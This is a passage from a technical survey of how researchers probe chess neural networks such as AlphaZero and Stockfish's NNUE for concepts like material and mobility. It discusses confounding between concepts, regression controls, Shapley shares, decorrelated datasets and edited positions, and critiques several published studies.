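The prediction of age in CamCan got worse but remained much better than guessing. The prediction of fluid intelligence was no longer distinguishable from guessing, which suggests that the model had relied on age. In UK Biobank, removing head motion made the prediction of age worse than guessing. But the scans did contain information about age beyond head motion. When Chyzhyk and colleagues tested the model on people chosen so that age and head motion were unrelated, the error was only 5.08. They conclude that the regression had removed variance that age and head motion share.

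An extra queen gives a player more mobility, so partialling out material also removes part of what mobility means. The residual measures whether a side's pieces are more active than their number and type would suggest. This is a sensible chess concept, but a low probe score for it doesn't show that the network fails to represent mobility in the ordinary sense.

Some sets of controls remove the concept entirely. Stockfish's total is essentially the sum of its terms, so regressing one term on the total and all the other terms leaves a residual close to zero. The same happens to the mobility difference if the controls include both White's mobility and Black's mobility.

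Deciding whether to control for the expected result is more difficult. Without this control, a probe for mobility can succeed by detecting who is winning. But mobility helps determine who wins, so controlling for the expected result removes some of mobility's own effect. It can also create a false detection if material isn't controlled for as well. Suppose that material and mobility are unrelated, have equal variances and contribute equally to the expected result. Among positions with the same expected result, more material then goes with less mobility. If the researcher controls only for the expected result, a probe of a layer that contains only material gets an r² of 0.50 for the mobility residual. Adding material to the controls removes this error.

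No list of controls is clearly right, so researchers could report one score that controls for material and phase and another that also controls for space, threats and the expected result. High scores on both would be strong evidence that a layer encodes mobility. If the layer scores well only with the shorter list, it may track something that mobility shares with space, threats or the expected result.

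When the overlap is very high, the residual may consist mostly of peculiarities in Stockfish's formula, such as which squares it excludes and how many points it gives a knight with five moves rather than four. There is no reason to expect a network to reproduce these. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the test with a plain count of legal moves. If the layer predicts the plain count's residual much better than the residual of Stockfish's term, the low score for Stockfish's term reflects the formula more than the network.

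## Fitting several concepts at once

Partialling out tests one concept at a time, so it is tempting to put all the concepts into one regression and let it sort out the credit. Whether this works depends on which side of the regression the concepts are on. Three different regressions fit the description:

| Regression | Predicts | From | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value regression | The network's evaluation | Concept labels | The output |
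| Activation regression | Each activation in a layer | Concept labels | How the layer varies with each concept |
| Multi-concept probe | Several concept labels | Activations | What a linear probe can read from the layer |

When concept labels are the predictors in a regression, the fit adjusts each label's weight for the others, so mobility gets a weight of zero if material already accounts for everything mobility could predict. A multi-concept probe makes no such adjustment because its labels are targets, so fitting several concepts at once does not remove the confound.

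### Probes trained side by side

A researcher who fits ridge probes for many concepts at once minimises

$$\sum_j \left( \lVert \mathbf{c}_j - Z\mathbf{w}_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert^2 \right)$$

where *Z* holds the activations and **c**<sub>j</sub> the labels for concept *j*. Each weight vector appears only in its own term, so the answer is the same as if the researcher had fitted every probe alone. In the earlier example of a layer that encodes only material, the mobility probe scores 0.36 whether it has no companions or a hundred. The absolute-value penalty of McGrath and colleagues, who fitted one probe per concept, splits up in the same way.

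Some methods link the probes, for instance by restricting them all to a few shared directions in the layer. This probably makes the problem worse, because probes for correlated concepts become more likely to use the same direction.

Comparing the trained probes' predictions is more useful. In the material-only layer, the mobility probe predicts 0.6*m* and the material probe predicts *m*, so their predictions correlate at 1, although the labels correlate at 0.6. If the layer encodes both concepts exactly, the predictions correlate at 0.6, as the labels do. Predictions that correlate much more strongly than their labels are therefore a warning sign of confounding. A researcher can check this from saved predictions, but noise in the probes can hide the effect.

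### What AlphaZero's evaluation follows

McGrath and colleagues used a value regression to find out which concepts AlphaZero's evaluation follows at each stage of training. They took six of Stockfish 8's difference terms, blended by game phase: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each by its standard deviation and fitted

$$\hat v = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b)$$

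to the network's value output at each checkpoint. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, and the network's own value output ends with the same function. The fit used 100,000 positions and minimised the average absolute error, because squared error had systematically underestimated the weights of pieces. (When Pálsson and Björnsson tried both for NNUE and for Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, squared error also gave slightly lower piece values, but the comparison between the two evaluations came out the same.)

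Material was the first concept to gain weight, at 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, though another passage in the study gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000 steps for mobility. Space emerged late and kept a comparatively low weight. Imbalance received a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing to the prediction.

In one respect, the weight on mobility is better evidence than a mobility probe's score. If AlphaZero's value depended only on Stockfish's material term, the other five weights would be about zero, however strongly those concepts correlated with material. The positive weight on mobility therefore means that the value rises with mobility when the other five concepts are held equal.

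That something has to pass through the network's layers, so the value regression tells us a little about them. Just before the final tanh, the value is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer of the value head, the part of the network that produces the evaluation. Because this sum is a linear function of that layer, the layer must explain at least as much of mobility's unique variance as the sum does. But McGrath and colleagues probed earlier layers, and the computation between those layers and the value isn't linear, so the same isn't guaranteed for them.

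A weight near zero is even weaker evidence about what the layers represent. Imbalance hardly affects the value prediction, yet probes for it peaked in an early layer. The network might use such a concept to choose moves, or combine it with something else before computing the value.

The order in which the weights emerged has some independent support. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, looked at samples of 100 games played between successive checkpoints before he saw the numerical results. He thought the network had only a crude understanding of material at 16,000 steps but a solid grasp of it at 32,000. He saw king safety in imbalanced positions as the main difference between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. His judgement doesn't depend on Stockfish's formulas, so overlaps between those formulas can't have affected it.

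The sizes of the weights are less reliable than their order. For example, the six concepts leave out passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), so any effect of passed pawns on the value will be partly included in the weights of whichever concepts correlate with them.

An imperfect material label causes a similar error. In the earlier case, the label measures the network's own version of material with a reliability of 0.8, and that version correlates with mobility at 0.6. If the value depends only on the network's version, mobility should have a weight of zero, but an ordinary linear regression on the two labels gives it a standardised weight of 0.17 and gives material 0.80.

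This may matter most around 32,000 training steps. In a companion regression on piece counts, AlphaZero's piece values settled near the conventional ones only after 128,000 steps. Until then, Stockfish's material term probably matched the network's valuation of material less closely, and some of the weight on mobility and threats may have reflected material value that the term missed.

### What collinearity does to the weights

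Collinearity is correlation among the predictors that is strong enough to make their separate weights unstable. The standard error of a weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R}}$$

where *R* is the concept's overlap with the other predictors. At the 0.69 that Slater's correlation implies for mobility and control of space, the factor is 1.8, and at an overlap of 0.90 it is 3.2.

With 100,000 positions, even the larger factor does little harm by itself. In a linear regression that explains half the variance, it would raise the standard error of a standardised weight from about 0.002 to 0.007. Small flaws in the labels are a bigger danger because they cause large changes in the weights, and more data doesn't fix those changes.

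AlphaZero's negative weight on imbalance may be an example. Suppose that the value correlates with material at 0.70 and with imbalance at 0.55, and that the two concepts correlate with each other at 0.80 (all three figures are invented). The standardised weight on imbalance is then

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.80\times 0.70}{1-0.80^2} \approx -0.03$$

although positions with a better imbalance score have higher values on average. If the value's correlation with imbalance were 0.60 instead of 0.55, the weight would be +0.11. We therefore can't conclude from the negative sign that AlphaZero dislikes bishop pairs. It is fair to say that imbalance adds little to a prediction that already uses material, which is close to how McGrath and colleagues put it.

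Dividing each concept by its standard deviation also makes the weights depend on the sample. Each weight then measures the effect of a typical difference in the concept, so material would get a smaller weight in a database where players resign as soon as they lose a piece, even if the network assigned the same value to each piece.

A researcher can check how severe collinearity is in a given set of positions by regressing Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation on its own terms and seeing how close the fitted weights come to their true value of 1. If they are far off, the weights fitted for a neural network on the same positions are unlikely to be interpretable.

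### The Shapley shares for NNUE

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* regressed the evaluation of Stockfish's small network on all thirteen handcrafted terms, did the same for the handcrafted evaluation, and divided the explained variance among the terms using Shapley values. To compute a concept's Shapley value, imagine adding the concepts to the regression one by one and recording how much r² rises when this concept enters. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. (The study estimated it from a sample of orders.)

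| Concept | NNUE | Handcrafted | NNUE, rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 0.550 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.073 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.025 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Five piece-specific terms together | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

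(The last column is a calculation from the published figures.)

The NNUE figures don't agree with the rest of the study. Shapley values must add up to the r² of the regression that includes every concept. The values for the handcrafted evaluation add up to 1.000, which is consistent with the reported r² of 0.999. The values for NNUE add up to 0.749, but the paper says the concepts explain less than half of the variation. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), the doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, has the same table and gives the r² as 0.497 in the caption of a nearby graph.

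Sampling error is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the increases in r² from adding the concepts in any single order also sum to the full r². The table and the graph may have used different positions or settings. The thesis code is public, so someone could probably settle this quickly. Until then, comparing the concepts with one another is safer than relying on the absolute figures.

The paper concludes that NNUE puts less weight on material than the handcrafted evaluation does. Its table divides each NNUE figure by the handcrafted one, which gives 0.72 for material. But the thirteen terms fit NNUE worse overall, which lowers most of its figures. Rescaling each figure as a share of what the concepts explain nearly removes the difference, with material at 55% in NNUE and 57% in the handcrafted evaluation. The study's regression on piece counts is better evidence for the conclusion,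 since it gives the pieces slightly lower values relative to a pawn in NNUE. The drop for king safety is much larger and remains after rescaling, at 2.5% in NNUE and 8.6% in the handcrafted evaluation.

Shapley shares also give credit to concepts that add nothing. Suppose the value depends only on material, and material correlates with mobility at 0.6. Material alone explains all the variance, mobility alone explains 0.36, and the two together explain all of it. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

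$$\text{material: } \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(1-0.36) = 0.82, \qquad \text{mobility: } \tfrac12(0.36)+\tfrac12(0) = 0.18$$

Mobility receives 18% of the credit, although its regression weight is zero.

According to the regression weights, NNUE relies less than the handcrafted evaluation on "winnable", the adjustment for endgames that are hard to win, but according to the Shapley values it relies on this term more. Correlation between concepts may explain the discrepancy. The sign of "winnable" depends on which side is ahead, so much of its Shapley share could come from its correlation with material and other advantages.

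A small Shapley share is more informative than a large one because it sets a tighter limit on what the concept can explain alone. Each concept enters first in about one order in thirteen, and the rise in r² is then the r² it explains alone. Adding a predictor never lowers the r² of a least-squares fit, so a concept alone can't explain more than thirteen times its Shapley value. This limit is about 0.30 for mobility, 0.25 for king safety and 0.03 for space.

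These limits help with one confound in the NNUE probes, the network's final evaluation. If a layer encoded only that evaluation, a mobility probe would score at most about 0.30 and a space probe at most about 0.03. A probe that scores well above its limit on these positions must be using information beyond the evaluation, but that information could still be material or game phase.

### Dividing up the variance

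Variance partitioning keeps the shared part separate instead of giving it to individual concepts. It needs three regressions, with material alone, mobility alone and both together:

- unique to material: r²(both) − r²(mobility)
- unique to mobility: r²(both) − r²(material)
- shared: r²(material) + r²(mobility) − r²(both)

In the example above, these come to 0.64, 0 and 0.36. The zero is correct, because mobility adds nothing. The Shapley calculation gave mobility 0.18 because it split the shared 0.36 equally between the two concepts.

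The shared part can be negative. If the value equals *m* − 0.6*c*, where *m* is material and *c* is mobility, mobility alone explains none of the variance, material alone explains 0.64 of it and the two together explain all of it, so the shared part is −0.36. The shared part is calculated by subtraction and is not literally an amount of variance. The number of parts grows quickly, to 63 for six concepts, so in practice a researcher would compare a few groups, such as piece counts and game phase against everything else.

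Variance partitioning can also use each activation in a layer as the target in turn, instead of the network's value. It then measures how much of the layer's variation only mobility explains. For a single activation, this is equivalent to partialling out. If the control labels are complete and the relationships are linear, mobility's unique share of the variation is above zero exactly when that activation can predict some of mobility's residual.

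Variance partitioning and probing can give different results when a probe can combine several activations. Suppose one activation equals *c* + 10*d* and another equals 10*d*, where *c* is mobility and *d* is unrelated to it and has the same variance. Mobility explains only 1% of the first activation's variance and none of the second's, but subtracting the second from the first gives mobility exactly. Variance partitioning would correctly show that mobility has little effect on the layer's activations, while a probe would correctly score 1. A low unique part in an activation regression is therefore not evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

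### A probe's weights and a concept's pattern

The same example shows why a probe's weights can misrepresent how a network encodes a concept. The probe gives the two activations weights of +1 and −1, but the second is unrelated to mobility and gets a weight only because it cancels the noise in the first. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in 2014. They distinguished a filter, which extracts the concept from the activations, from a pattern, which describes how the activations change with the concept. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

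For one concept and a least-squares probe, the pattern is

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\Sigma_z \mathbf{w}}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z})}$$

where Σ<sub>z</sub> is the covariance matrix of the activations. The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is unlikely in a trained chess network.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues for using patterns as concept vectors. In one of its simulations, there are two activations and the concept lies along the first. Multiplying the first activation by 1,000 shrinks its weight in a logistic regression accordingly, so the filter (the regression's weight vector) turns away from the concept's true direction. The paper also finds that filters are sensitive to the penalty and the random seed, particularly when data is scarce.

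We compute a pattern by regressing each activation on the concept label. For a yes/no concept, the pattern points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it, so it also includes the effects of everything correlated with the concept. In the earlier example, one activation equals material and another equals mobility, and an ordinary least-squares probe for mobility ignores material. If the two concepts have a correlation of 0.6, the pattern for mobility is (0.6, 1), because positions with higher mobility also tend to have more material. The pattern for material is (1, 0.6), and the cosine similarity of the two patterns is 0.88, even though each concept has its own activation.

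Patterns handle noise well, but they are more vulnerable than filters to correlations between chess concepts. Regressing the activations on the material and mobility labels together fixes this for the concepts included, giving patterns of (1, 0) for material and (0, 1) for mobility. In a layer that encodes only material, the same regression correctly gives mobility a pattern of zero.

### Disentangling concept vectors

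Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, take a different approach, which is to push the vectors apart. They start from patterns and add a penalty for similarity between the vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pattern}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert^2$$

Each row of *C* is a concept vector. The penalty is zero if all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A variant puts extra weight on chosen pairs, so researchers can separate the most similar vectors and mostly leave the others alone.

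Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, using two datasets. CelebA has photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, and attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, initially had very similar vectors. The other dataset has images of artificial birds, and the researchers gave each type of beak a 70% chance of appearing with a particular tail. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were at or close to right angles to each other in every experiment. They still separated images with a concept from images without it almost as well as before, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. The researchers also report that using the new vectors to add a concept such as "necktie" to generated faces brought in fewer correlated features.

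The method seems useful when researchers already know that a network represents both concepts, but it can't show whether a chess layer does. In the earlier example of a layer that encodes only material, both patterns point along material, and the penalty forces them apart anyway. With a strong penalty, the best-fitting pair of perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine with the material direction of 0.51 for mobility's vector and 0.86 for material's. The rest of each vector points in an arbitrary direction.

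If the activations barely vary in that arbitrary direction, the new mobility vector still ranks positions by material. Its area under the curve stays almost the same, and it looks like a separate concept because it is at a right angle to the material vector. The method would therefore do well on both of the measures used to judge it, even though the layer contains no separate representation of mobility. Measuring the area under the curve only among positions with equal material would reveal the problem, because it would fall to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

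A network may represent mobility and material as distinct concepts even if their directions aren't perpendicular. Forcing the probe vectors to be perpendicular would then move them away from the directions the network uses. Joint regression avoids this problem because it doesn't constrain the angle, but it still depends on good labels and roughly linear relationships.

Researchers also have to choose α, and they need suitable data to do it well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for stopping image classifiers from relying on confounds. Two of the methods use a concept vector for the confound. The most consistent method added altered images to the training data. The validation data contained so few examples in which the confound and the correct answer disagreed that the settings chosen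 with it were unreliable. Many of the methods also needed someone to label the confound by hand. Labelling is not a problem in chess, but a random sample may still contain few positions in which a side is well ahead in material and badly behind in mobility.

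## Choosing or building positions in which the concepts separate

Regression adjusts for material in the positions a researcher already has. The researcher can instead create a decorrelated dataset by choosing or building positions so that material and mobility no longer vary together, which means that information about material doesn't help a probe predict mobility.

Balancing the concept being probed, as McGrath and colleagues did for yes/no concepts, doesn't produce such a dataset. Suppose the positions divide like this (the shares are invented):

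| | High mobility | Low mobility |
|---|---|---|
| High material | 35% | 15% |
| Low material | 15% | 35% |

Suppose material and mobility are both high in 35% of positions and both low in another 35%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 15%. Half the positions have high mobility, but a probe that predicts high mobility exactly when material is high is right in 35% + 35% = 70% of positions. If the researcher keeps equal numbers of positions from all four combinations, the same probe is right only 50% of the time. The rarest combinations make up 15% each, so this keeps 4 × 15% = 60% of the positions.

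More data doesn't remove the confound if only the probed concept is balanced. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* could produce balanced datasets of any size, because its agents kept playing until there were enough positions with and without the concept. The procedure balanced only that concept, so a correlate could still have helped the probe. But a researcher could have such agents play until there were enough positions for each of the four combinations of concept and correlate, without having to shrink the dataset.

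Two levels are also too coarse for concepts that take a range of values. Splitting two normally distributed concepts at their averages gives the table above when they correlate at 0.59. Equalising the cells lowers the correlation between the underlying values only to 0.40, because within the "high material" row, positions with high mobility still tend to have more material. A regression from a material-only layer to mobility would still have an r² of 0.16.

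### Matching and reweighting

Matching avoids the coarse levels by pairing each high-mobility position with a low-mobility one that has exactly the same numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens on each side. The two positions then have the same game phase and the same material under any fixed set of piece values. Unlike partialling out, matching doesn't assume that the relationships are linear.

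Matching discards some positions. A rook ending with an unusual number of pawns may have no match in the database, so the matched sample will contain mostly common piece sets. Exact matches are also impossible for concepts such as king safety, which take many values. The researcher has to accept near matches, and some correlation can remain among them.

Stratifying is a looser version. The researcher sorts positions into groups with similar material or phase and trains or scores the probe within each group. Each yes/no control doubles the number of groups, so four controls and a yes/no concept give 32 cells. If the rarest cell contains 0.1% of the positions, cutting every cell to that size keeps only 3.2% of the data.

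Reweighting keeps every position but counts some more than others. In the example, each cell should have a weight of 25% in total, so positions in the common cells get a weight of 25/35 = 0.71 and those in the rare cells 25/15 = 1.67. The usual measure of how much data is left is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Reweighting gives an effective sample size of 84% of the original, compared with 60% when the researcher discards positions. However, it can't make up for having very few mixed positions. If each mixed cell held only 2% of the positions, the effective sample size would be 15% of the original.

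For concepts with a range of values, the problem appears even at moderate correlations. The weight that makes two normally distributed concepts independent is the product of their separate densities divided by their joint density. Once the correlation reaches 0.5, these weights have infinite variance. Real chess labels are bounded, so the weights would stay finite, but a few unusual positions could still dominate the fit. Researchers usually cap such weights, which brings back some of the correlation.

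All of these methods can create new correlations while removing old ones. A side with little material and high mobility has often sacrificed something for an attack. Giving such positions more weight removes the correlation between mobility and material but may strengthen the one between mobility and danger to the enemy king. It is worth recomputing the correlations among all the concepts in the finished dataset, not only the pair the researcher wanted to separate.

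### NNUE probes within groups of similar piece count

The probes of Stockfish's small network come closest to a stratified test. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* divided its positions into eight groups by the number of pieces on the board and scored the probes in each. The study shows the scores in a graph and describes them in words:

| Concept | Probe score across the eight groups |
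|---|---|
| Material | High in every group |
| Winnable, passed pawns | Higher with fewer pieces left |
| King safety, threats | Generally low; somewhat better early in the game, and again in the group with the second-fewest pieces |

The probe for material scores well in every group, so its overall score can't come only from distinguishing full boards from nearly empty ones. But most of these labels are differences between the two sides, and their main confound is which side is ahead, which still varies within every group.

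The groups don't hold phase fully constant either. A position with twelve pieces could have two kings and ten pawns, or two kings, two queens, four rooks and four pawns. Stockfish would place the second position much closer to a middlegame.

We also can't read the changes in r² between groups as changes in what the network represents, because r² depends partly on how much the label varies within each group. A probe whose errors have a variance of 20 scores 0.80 if the label's variance is 100, but only 0.50 if it is 40. The term "winnable" mainly concerns endgames, so it probably varies more there, and its score could rise for that reason alone. A probe score doesn't measure how relevant a concept is to the model, although the study describes "winnable" and passed pawns as becoming more relevant as pieces come off.

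### Training on one correlation and testing on the reverse

A researcher can also leave the training positions as they are and reverse the correlation in the test set. In the example, the mixed cells would hold 35% each and the others 15% each. The accuracy of a probe that reads only material drops from 70% to 30%, worse than guessing, while that of a probe that reads only mobility is unaffected.

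| What the probe reads | Ordinary test set | Equal cells | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material only | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Some of both | 88% | 80% | 72% |
| Mobility only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probe in the middle row is always right when material and mobility agree and right 60% of the time when they don't. Each entry in the row is the average of these two accuracies, weighted by how often the concepts agree. Studies could therefore report the two accuracies separately, which would let readers calculate the score for any mixture of positions.

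The drop is larger for a regression. If material and mobility correlate at 0.6 in training and −0.6 in testing, a mobility probe that uses only material has an R² of −1.08 on the test positions.

A bad result on the reversed set shows that the probe relied on material, but the layer may still represent mobility, because using both improved the probe's predictions on the training positions. To find out what the layer contains, the researcher has to train a new probe on equal cells or matched pairs. If that probe does no better than chance on similar test positions, the layer probably has no linear representation of mobility beyond what it shares with material.

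### A change of starting position

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tested its probes on positions from a different source, but not on positions where the correlation between concepts was reversed. It studied a transformer with 270 million parameters. Most of its positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, where each position illustrates a theme such as knight outposts or open files. The study added 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Players rated above 2200 annotated these positions, 40 for each of six concepts.

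The table gives the accuracy of the study's sparse concept vectors, which did best of its three kinds of probe.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83% | 77% | 74% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 85% | 76% | 69% |
| Centre control | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% | 72% |
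| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% | 76% |

The study reports a drop of 10–20% on Chess960 and concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns. Its own figures show smaller drops in most cases. Accuracy falls by 1 to 12 percentage points across the three kinds of probe and six concepts, with an average fall of 7.6 points.

Training the probes on Chess960 did not restore most of the lost accuracy, and for two of the concepts in the table accuracy fell by another five points or more. If the probes had failed only because they learned correlations peculiar to standard chess, this training should have restored most of their accuracy. One possible reason it didn't is that 40 examples of a concept are too few to train a probe well. The network may also represent unfamiliar positions less clearly, in which case the drop has nothing to do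 with correlates. With 40 positive and 40 negative test positions, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop for any single concept is weak evidence.

Chess960 shuffles the back rank, which should weaken correlations that come from particular openings. It doesn't remove correlations built into the concepts themselves. An extra rook attacks extra squares in Chess960 too, so a Chess960 test would be a poor way to separate mobility from material, neither of which was among the six concepts.

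### AlphaZero's concept vectors

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* finds concept vectors by contrasting pairs. For a concept such as space, it looks for the vector **v** with the smallest sum of absolute weights such that

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}$$

for every training pair, where **z**⁺ comes from a position with the concept and **z**⁻ from one without it. The score is the share of test pairs that satisfy the inequality, so a vector unrelated to the concept should score about 0.5.

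For the Stockfish terms, the study took 30,000 positions from human games. It counted the top 5% on each term as having the concept and paired them at random with the rest. For Leela, Kim and colleagues used a more extreme contrast, comparing the top 5% with the bottom 5%. Positions paired at random can also differ in any other way, including the number of pieces. The table shows the range of scores across four late layers for terms blended by game phase.

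| Concept | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Space | 1.0 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Threats | 0.9–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.4–0.7 |
| King safety | 1.0 (0.0 at one layer) | 1.0 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Passed pawns | 0.9–1.0 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Material | – | – | 0.6–0.7 |

Game phase may partly explain why the one-sided terms score higher. Most of these terms shrink as pieces come off, and the study's vector for phase itself scored 1.0 at all four layers. But a score rounds to 1.0 only if the vector satisfies at least 95% of the pairs. If the values were normally distributed, a vector that tracks only a correlate of a term would need a correlation of about 0.85 with the term to do that. Nobody has reported how strongly phase correlates with these terms, so this is only a possible explanation.

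The point of view could also matter, because AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move. If the difference labels are White minus Black whoever is to move, a direction that encodes "the player to move is ahead" would match the label when White is to move and contradict it when Black is, so it would score about 0.5 over many positions. This would help explain why even material scores only 0.6 to 0.7. One-sided terms could still score well through their correlation with game phase, since the total number of pieces on the board doesn't depend on who is to move.

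Some of the scores probably don't measure anything about AlphaZero. All six endgame terms for space and the queen (White, Black and the difference for each) have the same scores, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the four layers. Stockfish 8 most likely gives these terms no endgame value, which would make every label zero and the "top 5%" an arbitrary set of positions. Since meaningless labels can score 0.3, a score of 0.6 for a difference term isn't much evidence of detection. The 0.0 for White's king safety also looks like a fitting failure, since the middlegame version scores 1.0 at the same layer. As printed, the optimisation problem allows a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality with an objective value of zero.

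Pairing each position in the top 5% with one that has the same piece counts and side to move would fix much of this without changing the method. A vector that encoded only phase or material could then no longer rank one position in a pair above the other.

For concepts that involve a plan, the study contrasts two continuations instead of two positions. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and a worse line from the same position, and the vector must give the preferred line a higher value at each step. Both lines share the same opening, a similar phase and mostly the same pieces, so the comparison largely controls for these factors. On 14 themes from the Strategic Test Suite, the vectors satisfied an average of 90% to 92% of the test inequalities, depending on the layer.

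However, the two lines differ by design in how highly AlphaZero rates them. A line counted as worse only if its estimated result was clearly lower, the search visited it less often, or both. A vector that encoded only the expected result could therefore do well on every theme, including open files and knight outposts.

The study's own analysis suggests that many of its vectors overlap. Before comparing the concepts, it removed 580 of the 1,371 because they correlated above 0.99 with others. The remaining vectors still seem to carry some specific content. A weaker version of AlphaZero trained on positions chosen for one concept improved more on related concepts than on unrelated ones, even after the study allowed for some concepts being easier to learn.

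### Comparing neighbouring positions

The October 2026 study *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tests its coded rules with a stricter contrast. Each rule is true or false of a position, and the study checks whether the rule distinguishes good continuations from bad ones. The test also includes "nearby negatives", positions where play follows a good continuation for several moves before a weaker move loses the advantage.

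Nearby negatives expose rules that depend on an incidental feature of the position. One rule, "Black has a pawn on d6", was true of the good positions and false of the bad ones, but it was also true of a nearby negative. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy over the good, bad and nearby positions, so high accuracy on the good and bad positions can't offset low accuracy on the nearby ones.

The study's rules also allow a rough comparison of mobility with and without material held equal. The study measured how much more often each rule was true in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. The gap was 14.7 percentage points for "more legal moves than the opponent" and 9.0 points for another mobility rule, which required equal material and substantially greater mobility. The two rules define mobility differently, and the second can apply only when material is equal, so we can't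 treat 9.0 out of 14.7 as the share of mobility that is independent of material. But the 9.0-point gap supports Slater's finding that mobility still correlates with success when neither side is ahead in material.

Probing studies could borrow the idea of neighbours by comparing positions reached by two different quiet moves from the same position. The two positions have identical pieces, phase and history up to that move. After 1.e4 White would have 30 legal moves if it were White's turn again, while after 1.a3 White would have 19. A probe that detects only material should give the same output for both. Space also differs between these two positions, so the researcher would need other pairs in which mobility changes and space doesn't. Such pairs are legal and easy to produce, but many will include a move that no strong player would choose.

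### Editing positions

Sometimes the games contain too few of the required positions, and the researcher has to build them. For the presence of each type of piece, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* took 100 positions with the piece and made 100 counterparts by deleting it. The vectors scored 1.0 at all four layers, in many cases after training on about ten examples.

Deleting a queen changes material, mobility, phase and usually the expected result, even though every other piece stays in place. A vector that tracked only the total value of the pieces on the board would rank every such pair correctly, so a perfect score doesn't show that AlphaZero represents the queen separately. Replacing a knight with a bishop would be a better test for those two pieces, since their textbook values are equal, though their mobility would still differ.

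Placing pieces at random can break more correlations than deleting them. In the Hex study, random stones worked well as a control because stones can legally occupy almost any cell. Random chess positions, however, often have exposed kings, undefended queens and pawn structures that no game would produce. A network that has never seen similar positions may represent mobility poorly in them, and a low probe score would then be weak evidence of how it handles real games. It therefore makes sense to train and test the probe on edited positions, then check it on real positions with the rarest combinations of concepts.

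Some combinations of concept values are impossible. A side with only a king and pawns can't have high mobility by Stockfish's definition, and Stockfish's total evaluation can't change while all its terms stay the same. The researcher has to drop these combinations or ask a narrower question, such as whether the layer represents mobility in positions where each side has at least two rooks.

Other edits are possible but have side effects, as in McGrath and colleagues' example of the pinned queen. Put White's king on e1 and queen on e3, and Black's king on f8 and rook on e8, with White to move. The rook attacks the queen, which shields the king. Suppose we want to switch off the label "the queen can be captured":

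| Edit | Can the queen be captured? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the queen to h3 | No | White is in check |
| Delete the rook | No | Black loses 5 points of material and all its mobility |
| Move the rook to a8 | No | The pin disappears; the rook can reach 11 squares instead of 9 |
| Put a black pawn on e5 | No | Black gains a point of material; the e-file is no longer open |
| Move White's king to g1 | Yes | The pin disappears |

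If it were Black's turn, moving the queen to h3 would produce an illegal position, because White's king would be in check on Black's move.

No row is a clean test, but the edits have different side effects, so the rows can be informative together. Suppose a probe outputs "no" after each of the first four edits and "yes" after the last. Material can't explain this, because material falls in one of the first four edits, rises in another and stays the same in two. Check can't explain it either, since only one of the edits produces check. Nor can the pin, because the last edit removes it without changing the output. This pattern would prove little in a single position, but over several hundred it would be good evidence that the probe responds to whether the queen can be captured and not to one of these correlates.

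## Experiments that remove or change a concept

Researchers can also change the network instead of the positions, by withholding a concept during training or by deleting or amplifying it in the activations. These experiments can provide evidence that the network uses a concept, which a probe score alone can't. Correlated concepts are still a problem, because an intervention aimed at mobility may also change material.

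| Experiment | What the researcher changes | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the concept, then play games | Training data | Use |
| Retrain without the concept, then probe again | Training data | Representation |
| Erase the concept, then probe for other concepts | Activations | Representation |
| Erase or amplify the concept, then look at the moves | Activations | Use |
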